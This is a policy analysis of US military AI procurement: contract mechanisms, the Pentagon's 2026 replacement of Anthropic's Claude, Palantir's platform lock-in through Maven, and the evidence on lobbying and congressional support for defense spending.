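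OTs can produce something like Rogerson's prize for software, because a successful prototype can go straight to production if the Pentagon awarded the prototype deal competitively. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, noticed this rule while reading the 2016 defense act. Her office began to pair OTs with a quick contest in which companies pitch solutions to a stated problem. The Pentagon treats this contest as competitive, so the winner can later go straight to production.

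The number of OT awards more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. Their value was only $1.8 billion in 2016. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) gives the amounts for recent years, adjusted for inflation:

| Fiscal year | Prototype OTs | Production OTs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 2022 | $10.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.8 billion |
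| 2023 | $14.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $18.2 billion |

The total for 2021 includes $3.4 billion that the Army spent on a COVID-19 vaccine. For earlier years, the best figures cover consortia, which are groups of firms, universities and nonprofits that work in the same field of technology. DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency per GAO* (2022) reports that $24 billion in OTs went through consortia between fiscal years 2019 and 2021. By GAO's count, the largest recipients were the consortia for medical defense ($8 billion), armaments ($5 billion) and aviation and missiles ($2.6 billion), so much of this spending had little to do with AI.

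Production OTs made up only about a tenth of the money from 2021 to 2024, but this share does not show how many prototypes lead to a lasting purchase, because a prototype can also lead to production under a standard contract. The Pentagon does not reliably track how often this happens. Its report to Congress for 2023 appeared to list 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts.

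GAO also examined 18 weapons efforts that used prototype OTs. Ten planned to switch to standard contracts without using the power to skip competition, partly because officials can see more of the supplier's costs under standard contracts. Only two planned to use that power. One was a Space Force command-and-control system for missile-warning satellites, and officials thought skipping competition suited it because it was small and mostly software. The sample does not represent all OTs, but it suggests that the power to skip competition may matter more for AI than for missiles or vehicles.

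A production OT does not guarantee a long commitment. By April 2025, the Army had committed only about $1.4 billion to its production OT with Microsoft for headsets, a small part of the original ceiling. The Pentagon's background-check system is less reassuring. It began as a prototype OT in 2018 and was supposed to be in full use by 2019. Despite delays, the responsible agency awarded a production OT in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025.

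It is also unclear who receives the money. Toh and Ayoub write that most OT dollars have gone to the big prime contractors, but GAO's findings make this hard to confirm. GAO found that about 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which a "nontraditional" contractor, meaning one that does not typically sell to the military, played a significant part, but the Pentagon does not know how much those contractors received. The category is also broad enough to include Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion in four years. Frank Kendall, the former head of weapons buying, encouraged OTs in some cases but told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they were also the perfect way to make "sweetheart deals".

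### Checking the price

Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a supplier that faces too little competition must give the government cost data and certify that they are "accurate, complete and current". If the data turn out to be wrong, the government can reclaim money. Toh and Ayoub describe how Congress has narrowed this duty, which applied to contracts above $100,000 in 1962 but only to those above $10 million by 2025. OTs, nontraditional contractors and products that count as commercial are exempt.

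The commercial exemption is based on the assumption that sales to other customers keep prices reasonable. Congress weakened that assumption in the 1990s by including products merely "of a type" that the public buys. Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after the engine received commercial status. The Pentagon has since applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System and to Anduril's underwater drones. Both resemble commercial products, but a shipping company does not need software that handles classified targets, so the price it pays for a commercial version is a poor guide to what the military should pay.

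Opponents of the rule say that the paperwork drives new firms away, and Bowne's findings on AI companies' preferences partly support this. The Pentagon would also learn less from cost data on an AI model than on a helicopter engine, because the model's main cost is training, which its maker spreads over millions of civilian users. Even so, the exemptions make it hard for the Pentagon to notice when an AI supplier starts charging more because the Pentagon depends on it.

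### Investors who need growth

Many military AI firms rely on venture capital funds, which expect most of their investments to fail and need a few to grow enormously. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups and nine fail, its stake in the tenth must become worth $300 million for the fund to triple its money. A firm that earns an 8 percent fee on its costs will rarely grow that fast, but one that sells the same software to every command might.

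This could make startups more dependent on rising military demand than the older contractors are. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub, about 66 times its Pentagon revenue of $912 million in fiscal year 2025. Anduril has other customers, but investors who pay that price are counting on much larger sales. They could suffer severe losses if the defense budget stayed flat, while Lockheed Martin would be able to tolerate it.

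The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, as arguing that the new defense culture's emphasis on speed and scale suits venture investors. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) goes further, describing a "financialized militarization" in which investment both responds to great-power rivalry and drives it. Venture deals in defense technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, and the essay argues that a stable world increasingly conflicts with investors' returns.

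There is good evidence that investment responds to rivalry, since European defense investment surged after Russia invaded Ukraine, but much weaker evidence that investment drives rivalry. Phenomenal World points out that BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in Western arms makers and have each put roughly $1.9 billion into Chinese military firms on American blacklists. But index funds buy almost everything, and a war with China would probably cost their investors far more in civilian shares than they gained in military ones. Specialized venture funds have a much clearer stake in military growth.

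Defenders of venture funding reply that private investors, unlike taxpayers, pay for their own mistakes. Rebellion Defense, an AI startup with $150 million in venture capital, was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding. It staked its future on a Pentagon contract for a battlefield AI tool but failed to win it in 2023. Brenes and Hartung, in their Quincy Institute brief, concede that the losses were entirely private, but they fear that the government would be tempted to rescue a similar firm that already held large contracts, much as Kurth's bail-out imperative would predict. Private money protects the public best while a product is still a prototype, because the Pentagon would have found it much harder to let Rebellion fail if soldiers had already depended on its tool.

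## How hard is it for a military to change its AI suppliers?

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, Anthropic's foundation model, while the United States was at war with Iran and many officers relied on the tool. Officials said replacing it took about seven months, while one contractor had expected 12 to 18. This is the best test so far of how much a military depends on an AI supplier, but it involved only the foundation model, which is probably one of the easiest parts of a military AI system to replace.

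### What has to be redone

The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, illustrates the parts of a military AI system. It runs in a commercial cloud, on rented computers in a technology company's data centers. Palantir's platform combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports on one map, where an officer can choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. Computer-vision models within the platform mark possible targets in images, and language models such as Claude answer questions and summarize documents. The system also includes the people who have learned to use it.

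New software on a military network needs an authority to operate, a responsible official's formal decision that its risks are acceptable. The Pentagon grades its cloud networks by "Impact Level". According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that getting from a call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A supplier that already has approval therefore has a long head start over one that still needs it.

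Moving a system to another company's cloud means transferring the data, rewriting whatever depends on the first company's own tools, and getting the result approved again. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the military sometimes relies so heavily on one vendor that it has little freedom to choose a better platform. They link to a report in The Register about a custom Navy cloud that could not leave Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild. The Pentagon split its 2022 cloud contract among four companies, which lets officials place new work with any of them, but a system built for Azure would still need rewriting and reapproval to move to Amazon's cloud.

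Data are harder to move when they come from many places. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many military sensors use custom formats, so a new platform would need a working connection to each source. If each connection took two engineers a month, all 179 would take about 30 engineer-years. That is a lot of work, but a big contractor could finish it in six months with 60 engineers. Testing the connections and getting permission to use classified sources could well take longer than writing the code.

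A new platform would also have to reproduce the steps that officers now follow on Maven's screens. Officers may not be able to return to their old tools, since Stanley said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Maven's users would also need retraining, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that there are roughly 80,000. Two days of training for each would take about 700 working years in total.

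Replacing only the language model leaves most of this in place. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that installing a different model is simple. Adapting everything people have built around the old one is slow. Users write prompts to suit a particular model and chain them into automated workflows, which may fail when another model answers differently. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

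### The removal of Claude

Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Palantir made it available from late 2024. In February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still limited to unclassified settings. A Pentagon official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A day later, a senior official predicted that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

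The Pentagon moved to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use them. President Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. Courts have disagreed about the designation, and an appeals court upheld it in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

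Two weeks after Hegseth's order, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story in Air Force Times, reported considerable resistance. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still building workflows with it. Others had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude used to do. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows for Maven, and a source said it would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed the 18-month figure to Pentagon users, but in the Reuters story only Saunders gives it.

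| Date in 2026 | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| Late February | Trump gives the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude |
| March 3 | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Mid-March | Saunders's estimate implies completion between March and September 2027 |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other firms for classified networks |
| Around the end of August | The six months run out |
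| September 10 | A Pentagon official puts the migration at about 90 percent |
| October 11 | Palantir's technology chief says that Claude has been replaced |

The September figure comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He told reporters that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that the remaining classified systems would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. The replacements he named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

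If these accounts are right, the Pentagon finished about a month after its own deadline and about five months sooner than Saunders's lower estimate. But both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells the platform that the models fit into. On October 26, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was far from clear that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology, but the reports they link to about its struggle to do so date from March and are weak evidence about October. The official account of the timing is probably close to the truth. Sankar's claim that the change had no operational impact is harder to accept, because people who go back to Excel have lost something, although he may have meant only that combat operations did not suffer.

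The forecast probably failed because Saunders described the normal approval process, and this was not a normal case. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. By May, two months after Hegseth's order, eight companies had approval for secret and more highly classified networks. In September, Stanley was still quoting up to 18 months for ordinary purchases, so a firm trying to replace a competitor without the president's help would probably wait much longer.

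GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot portal, shows the more usual pace. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude out. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the other two arrived on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. Security checks may not explain the whole delay, since the companies also had to agree on terms and adapt their products.

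The Pentagon also never had to work without a language model. Reuters' sources said in March that the military was still using Claude in its operations, despite the blacklisting, so officials could keep the old model running until a new one was ready. The episode shows that the Pentagon can replace one model with another within months, but not how well the military would fight if it had to switch its models off.

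### Do the replacements work as well?

Switching suppliers can mean worse performance, but people who have used the models disagree about which ones are better. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

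Both could be right, because the models changed between March and September. A newer ChatGPT might easily beat the version of Claude that the Pentagon had been using, but it might not beat the version the Pentagon would have had without the ban. AI companies release better models so often that a military can change suppliers and still see its tools improve, so it would hardly notice what it had lost by switching.

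One official at a September conference told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, which did not let this person build AI agents or connect the chatbot to an inbox. Claude might have done no better with the same restrictions, so the comparison is not strong evidence that the replacements are worse. These are all impressions, some from people with a stake in the answer. A test of several models on the same military tasks would be much better evidence.

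### Palantir's hold on the platform

Palantir's position is stronger than Anthropic's was. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. To drop Palantir, the Pentagon would have to replace the platform, whereas if it owned the software, it could hire another firm to maintain it.

Stanley defends licensing by arguing that the supplier handles development and the military can keep improving the product during the license period. These are real benefits, since the government has often built software slowly and badly, but they apply during the contract. The military's dependence on the supplier becomes a problem when the contract ends.

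The Pentagon has meanwhile been making Maven more permanent. On March 9, 2026, less than a week after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record by the end of September. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said this status is as permanent as a program can get in the department. A former senior defense official said that if Palantir's software became the main platform for CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders, it "would lock them in for a decade".

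The new status would also affect users. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown, explained that the armed services tend to organize training and maintenance for a system only once it becomes a program of record. Courses, manuals and doctrine written for Maven would then make any other platform seem unfamiliar. This is the coordination effect Pierson described, and officials would be creating it on purpose to make the current system work better.

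Feinberg's order contained almost two dozen tasks, including moving Maven's contracts to an existing Army agreement and making a different office responsible for the system's security authorization, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In August, a few weeks before the deadline, an official said that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That wording leaves room for a different arrangement but doesn't suggest that the Pentagon was considering leaving Palantir.

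The Army signed its agreement with Palantir on July 31, 2025. It lasts ten years, has a ceiling of $10 billion and merges 75 contracts, made up of 15 prime contracts held by Palantir or another company and 60 related ones (Washington Technology, *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army*, 2025). The U.S. Army (2025) presented it as a way to get software to soldiers faster and stop paying middlemen's fees. Officials estimate in the U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* that the first agreements of this kind could together save up to $5.3 billion.

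Those savings may be real, but when 75 contracts expire at different times, each expiry gives some office a reason to look at competitors. Merging the contracts removes those occasions and makes reordering from Palantir the easiest option for every office. The Army can still buy elsewhere, since a spending ceiling does not oblige it to spend the money, but an officer who wants to do so has to run a separate purchase.

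In March 2026, the Army ordered a year of intelligence software licenses and support staff from Palantir for up to $38.7 million, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract data. The Army bought without competition, on the grounds that only one company could provide the product. HigherGov lists the same justification for a three-year order of up to $6.8 million that the Army's intelligence school placed that month. Once an office has decided to use Palantir's software, the justification is almost automatic because only Palantir can license it, but a rival's product might still have met the underlying need.

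In August 2026 Feinberg went further, telling officials in a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir" to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to fund them until the end of 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) reports that he credited the company with helping the Pentagon and its prime contractors understand delays in making munitions. According to Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026), the memo does not mention the justifications the law requires for purchases without competition. A Pentagon official called such memos routine and said other companies had received similar ones, but declined to name any.

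Feinberg did not specify which Palantir products the money would buy, and the official declined to say, so it is unclear whether any will go to Maven. If the money pays for the munitions work that Feinberg praised, it will strengthen Palantir's place in missile production. The prime contractors there might also have to change their tools if the Pentagon changed its supplier.

Still, Palantir does not always win. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries, refused to consider a commercial product for its new data analysis system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Palantir filed a protest, arguing that the agency was breaking the law and wasting money. An agency that could not manage without Palantir would be unlikely to exclude it from the bidding. Probasco thinks that Maven has grown because people like it. If so, the Pentagon's repeat orders are weak evidence of lock-in.

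### Contract ceilings and actual spending

News reports about military AI often give the largest number available, which is usually the ceiling, or the most the government may order. An obligation is money it has legally committed, and payment comes later. The figures for Palantir differ enormously depending on which of these a writer uses.

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Army agreement, 2025 to 2035 | $10 billion | Ceiling |
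| Maven contract through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Ceiling |
| Wider access to Maven, fiscal year 2027 | Over $1.5 billion | Request to Congress |
| "Funding Palantir" memo, to March 2027 | $243.9 million | Upper limit on funding |
| Army order for intelligence software, one year | $38.7 million | Maximum value of an order |
| Purchases through one fast-track method, fiscal year 2025 | $27 million | Obligations |

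The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. Officials have told the offices that run Maven to move its contracts to the Army agreement, so some dollars could count toward several rows. OrangeSlices AI's *US Army cuts out middle man* (2025) reports that the agreement has fixed-price terms, which set what the Army pays for an order but not how much it will order.

The last row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) and covers only unclassified purchases through "commercial solutions openings", a simplified way to buy new technology. Palantir's $27 million was 40 percent of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent this way, so the total was less than $70 million. Palantir earns much more from its other military contracts, some of which involve classified work. The row therefore badly understates Palantir's military income,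 and the $10 billion ceiling may overstate it about as badly.

The budget request is the most revealing figure in the table. Congress can cut it, but it shows what officials want to buy when they have to give up something else for it. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for more money to expand access to Maven than the old contract allowed for the entire period through 2029. That contract initially had a ceiling of $480 million when it began in May 2024. CSIS gives a larger request of $2.3 billion, which also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

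Anthropic's contract for its model was worth at most $200 million in total. The Pentagon now wants to spend more than seven times that on access to the platform in one year.

### Replaceable models, durable platforms?

The Pentagon concluded from the dispute that it should never again depend on one model. Michael said in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading company changes every month or so. The Pentagon acted on this in May 2026 through agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). SpaceX now includes xAI, the maker of Grok (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

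The list mixes companies that mainly sell models with companies that mainly sell cloud computing, so the eight can't all replace one another. After a company signs an agreement, Palantir still has to connect the company's model to its platform before soldiers can use it in Maven. Even so, the Pentagon went from one language model on its classified networks to several in less than a year, and Sankar says people who build applications on the platform can now choose among them.

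Easier switching between models probably strengthens Palantir. If four models can do the same work, their makers have to compete on price, and none gains much leverage by threatening to leave. Palantir, which owns the connection to all four, faces no such competition on that platform. Sankar said that the ability to choose and switch models has been driving Palantir's commercial growth. The Pentagon's protection against lock-in to any one model maker may therefore depend on lock-in to Palantir.

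There are good reasons to doubt that platforms are permanent, though. Maven replaced several older systems, each with trained users and established data connections. Palantir took over as the main partner on Project Maven after Google left in 2018, when the project was much smaller. AI may also make switching easier. CSIS notes that AI agents now do most of the programming at many technology companies, and the same agents could rewrite data connections and convert old workflows for a competitor.

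The difference between the layers also partly reflects what the Pentagon has tried. It has removed a model, under a presidential order and with several good substitutes available, but it has not tried to remove Palantir. The evidence for lock-in at the platform layer therefore consists of contracts, ownership and plausible costs. Removing Palantir might go faster than officials expect, just as Saunders's forecast for Claude proved too pessimistic. It would still be harder than removing a model, because no equally tested competitor already has 179 data sources connected.

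NATO also bought a version of the Maven Smart System, completing the purchase on March 25, 2025, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. That September, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on military AI, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Allies that share a platform can exchange targets and maps more easily, so each ally that joins gives the others another reason to stay. NATO's short timetable also suggests that adopting Maven is much quicker than leaving it would be.

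### The commitment to AI-assisted targeting

Replacing Claude did little to weaken the Pentagon's commitment to AI in targeting, and may have strengthened it. While staff were removing the model, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, and the Pentagon asked for a large increase in Maven's budget. Officials argued about which language models to use, but they did not treat the removal as a chance to find out whether targeting needed one.

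Language models also account for only part of Maven's speed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, Maven without a language model would still be ten times as fast as the methods it replaced. The Pentagon could have lost Claude altogether and still had most of its reasons for wanting AI-assisted targeting.

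The military depends on such tools mainly because it would need far more people without them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He was promoting his own product, and an exercise is easier than a war, so the true saving may be smaller. But even if Maven cut the staff needed by only 90%, a commander who gave it up would have to find ten times as many trained people or accept far fewer strikes.

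The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. Once commanders plan for that pace, a slower method looks like a failure even if it would have been adequate a few years earlier. Stanley expressed this attitude in September, calling the old way of working "the most risky course of action".

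None of this proves program lock-in in the strict sense, because the Pentagon may be right that Maven is the better tool, and the military may still have enough analysts to work without it. Proof would require a case in which officials judged that less automated targeting was better, for instance because AI had led to too many mistaken strikes, but found they could no longer do it.

However, a single company can no longer interrupt the program by refusing to supply it, because several models are available. The Pentagon had to find new partners when Google left in 2018, and it lost months of work when Anthropic refused in 2026. If OpenAI objected to a use of its model next year, officials could turn to Google or xAI, or run Nemotron on the government's own computers without asking any company for permission.

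## Do military contracts create political constituencies?

A military AI program that can survive losing any one supplier still needs money from Congress every year, and people who gain from the program can help it get that money. Researchers have looked for this kind of influence for decades and found surprisingly little evidence that contracts determine how members of Congress vote, except perhaps in districts that rely heavily on the arms industry. Most big AI firms earn little of their income from the military, so the constituency for military AI is probably a few specialized firms and their investors.

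### Gains for a few, costs for many

Suppose a weapon costs $300 million a year and supports 1,500 jobs at one plant. If Congress canceled the weapon, about 150 million taxpayers would save an average of $2 a year each, which is too little for anyone to campaign over. The workers could lose their jobs and the manufacturer its profit, so they have a strong reason to call their representative. Members of Congress can also support one another's programs, and together they may keep a dozen weapons that most voters would drop.

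Representatives have a reason to listen to constituents who want federal spending, because it can win votes. The effect is hard to measure because members in danger of losing their seats may try harder to bring money home, which makes the spending look ineffective. *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes* addresses this problem by using spending in the rest of the state to estimate the effect of spending in the district. The two tend to rise and fall together, but spending elsewhere should have little to do with the strength of the local challenger. The paper finds that an extra $100 per resident, or $60 million in a district of 600,000 people, gains the incumbent as much as 2 percent of the vote. The estimate covers most kinds of federal spending, so the effect of military contracts could be larger or smaller.

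Manufacturers can widen a weapon's political support by hiring subcontractors in many congressional districts. Political scientist Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) traces military contracts down to subcontracts and reports that the median district had no prime contract but did have one subcontract (Appendix 6.1). Companies may spread the work on purpose, as critics suspect, but weapons also need specialized parts from firms all over the country, so a wide spread does not prove a political motive.

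Some economists think these constituencies are useful. National defense protects people whether or not they campaign for it, so voters may demand too little of it. According to the Independent Institute's summary of *Arms, Politics, and the Economy*, Dwight Lee argued in the book that lobbying by the military-industrial complex helps make up for this. But Jeffrey Rogers Hummel and Don Lavoie argued in the same book that the government and its suppliers would push spending too high, because they get the benefits while everyone else pays.

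### Do contracts change votes?

Most statistical studies have not found that members of Congress vote for weapons because their districts build them, though critics of the Pentagon often say so. Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) found less vote-buying through contracts than people commonly assume. Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf's *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2017) studied World War II contracts worth over $3 trillion in today's money. A state's industrial capacity before the war strongly predicted how much it received, while politics was secondary at best. But officials feared losing the war, which gave them unusually good reasons to ignore politics.

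Mayer did find political influence below the level of the prime contract. Members of Congress cannot easily dictate which firm wins a weapons contract, but they have much more say over subcontractors, who do about half of the work. They are even more protective of military bases. According to the Independent Institute, Congress blocked all major base closures between 1977 and 1987, despite the Pentagon's protests. A base closure is certain to hurt one place, while a vote on a new missile also concerns how to defend the country, so party and ideology have more influence on it.

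Studies of recorded votes may also miss much of contractors' influence. In *The Phantom Menace*, a paper on missile defense, Jarvis (2001) argued that members vote with their party because an opponent can attack them over a vote at the next election. Few voters notice which bills a member cosponsors, so donors and local employers may have more influence over cosponsorship than over votes.

Another reason earlier studies found so little, according to Thorpe, is that they treated a defense plant as equally important wherever it stood. A plant with 2,000 workers hardly matters to Los Angeles but could be the main employer in a rural county. Thorpe therefore mapped the sites of major contractors and compared them with votes in the House of Representatives. One vote, listed in Thorpe's *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes*, was on a 1993 amendment to cut $1.2 billion from a defense bill, which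 failed 188 to 244. Thorpe said in UW Today's *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book 'The American Warfare State'* (2014) that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from districts that relied on it heavily.

Thorpe's measure of dependence is rough, however. It multiplies the number of defense facilities in a district by a score for low population density. The figures in Thorpe's *Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics* imply that one version of this score subtracts the district's density from that of the most crowded district, about 196,600 people per square mile. A suburb with 2,000 people per square mile would therefore score only 1 percent lower than nearly empty countryside. Although this version separates crowded cities from other places, it gives a suburb nearly the same score as a small town with one big employer.

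Support for military spending depends on party far more than the idea of a "military-industrial complex" might suggest. On the scale used in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (Thorpe, 2016), where 0 means always opposing military spending and 1 means always supporting it, Democrats averaged 0.41 and Republicans 0.88. Thorpe argues that the parties' positions partly followed where defense money was spent. Democrats were the stronger supporters in the 1950s, but defense work went disproportionately to the South and West, and by the 1980s those regions had turned Republican and the parties had switched positions. However, voters there may have favored a strong military anyway, and companies may have built plants where they expected to be welcome. Thorpe also accepts that fear of foreign enemies helps keep budgets large.

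The end of the Cold War is a difficult case for theories of local dependence. Thorpe writes that Congress eliminated no weapons production lines after the Soviet Union fell, even though defense secretaries and generals testified that many were no longer needed. Yet the military budget fell by about a third in real terms from its 1980s peak. Constituencies seem better at protecting particular programs than at keeping total spending high once a rival has disappeared.

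### Do donations and lobbying work?

In 2022 the armed services committees voted to add tens of billions of dollars to the Pentagon's budget request. Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* compares those votes with campaign donations from the arms industry. Members who voted for the increase had received an average of $151,722, compared with $42,967 for those who voted against it.

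That difference does not show that money changed anyone's vote. Arms makers have good reason to give to members who already agree with them, to keep them in office. They also give more to powerful committee members, who may support bigger budgets for other reasons. A large defense plant in a member's district or state may also explain both the donations and the vote.

Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, avoided some of these problems by comparing each member's votes on two sugar subsidy measures. This controls for lasting differences between members, such as their ideology or the number of sugar farms in their districts. They found strong evidence that changes in donations affected how members voted. Military spending may be harder to influence with donations, because voters care more about defense than about sugar.

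Older studies give less support to the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that only one in four earlier studies supported it. In 2000, defense firms and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties, and the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement, or about one cent in donations for every $100 in contracts. If donations this small could buy contracts, the firms should have given much more.

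Political connections may have more influence on which firm wins. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) examined military contracts just before and after the attacks of September 2001. The surge in spending was a surprise, so firms could not have started lobbying to profit from it. In ProMarket, an economics publication, they report that contracts rose by 47 percent for firms that lobbied and 11 percent for defense firms that did not. For a typical firm with $1.9 million in contracts beforehand, the difference is about $660,000. The advantage went mainly to firms poorly placed to help the war effort, which makes merit a less likely explanation.

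Ağca and Igan say that their data cannot establish a causal link, because firms that lobby may differ from other firms in ways the data do not capture. Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024), in *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, found a similar pattern worldwide, with connected firms winning more and larger contracts.

Lock-in would feed an arms race only if lobbying increased total spending on military AI or preserved a program that Congress would otherwise end. If Palantir used its connections to take a contract from Lockheed Martin, total spending would stay the same. Taxpayers might get a worse product, but China would have no new reason to arm.

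Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, gives a small example in which lobbying may have added to the budget. A Texas congressman put a $2.6 million no-bid contract for an engineering firm in his district into a defense spending bill, though the Pentagon had not asked for the money. Five weeks after Congress approved the bill, he received $24,000 from the firm for his campaign. He and the firm denied any connection, and Davis says the congressman broke no law. The contract was less than one hundred-thousandth of the $461 billion bill.

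### What AI firms spend on politics

AI suppliers have recently begun spending much more on politics. Nine AI firms that work with the Pentagon increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, according to a July 2026 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Donations from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

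Part of the 60 percent may reflect the electoral calendar. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024) points out that military firms typically give more in presidential election years, and 2024, unlike 2022, was one. The decade-long rise in lobbying is harder to explain this way, although some of today's AI suppliers did not exist when it began.

These sums are still small compared with the older contractors'. Toh and Ayoub's Brennan Center report compares two AI firms with the two largest defense contractors. The last column of the table divides each firm's lobbying spending by its military revenue.

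| Firm | Lobbying in 2025 | Military revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of military revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | $0.15 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | $1.86 |

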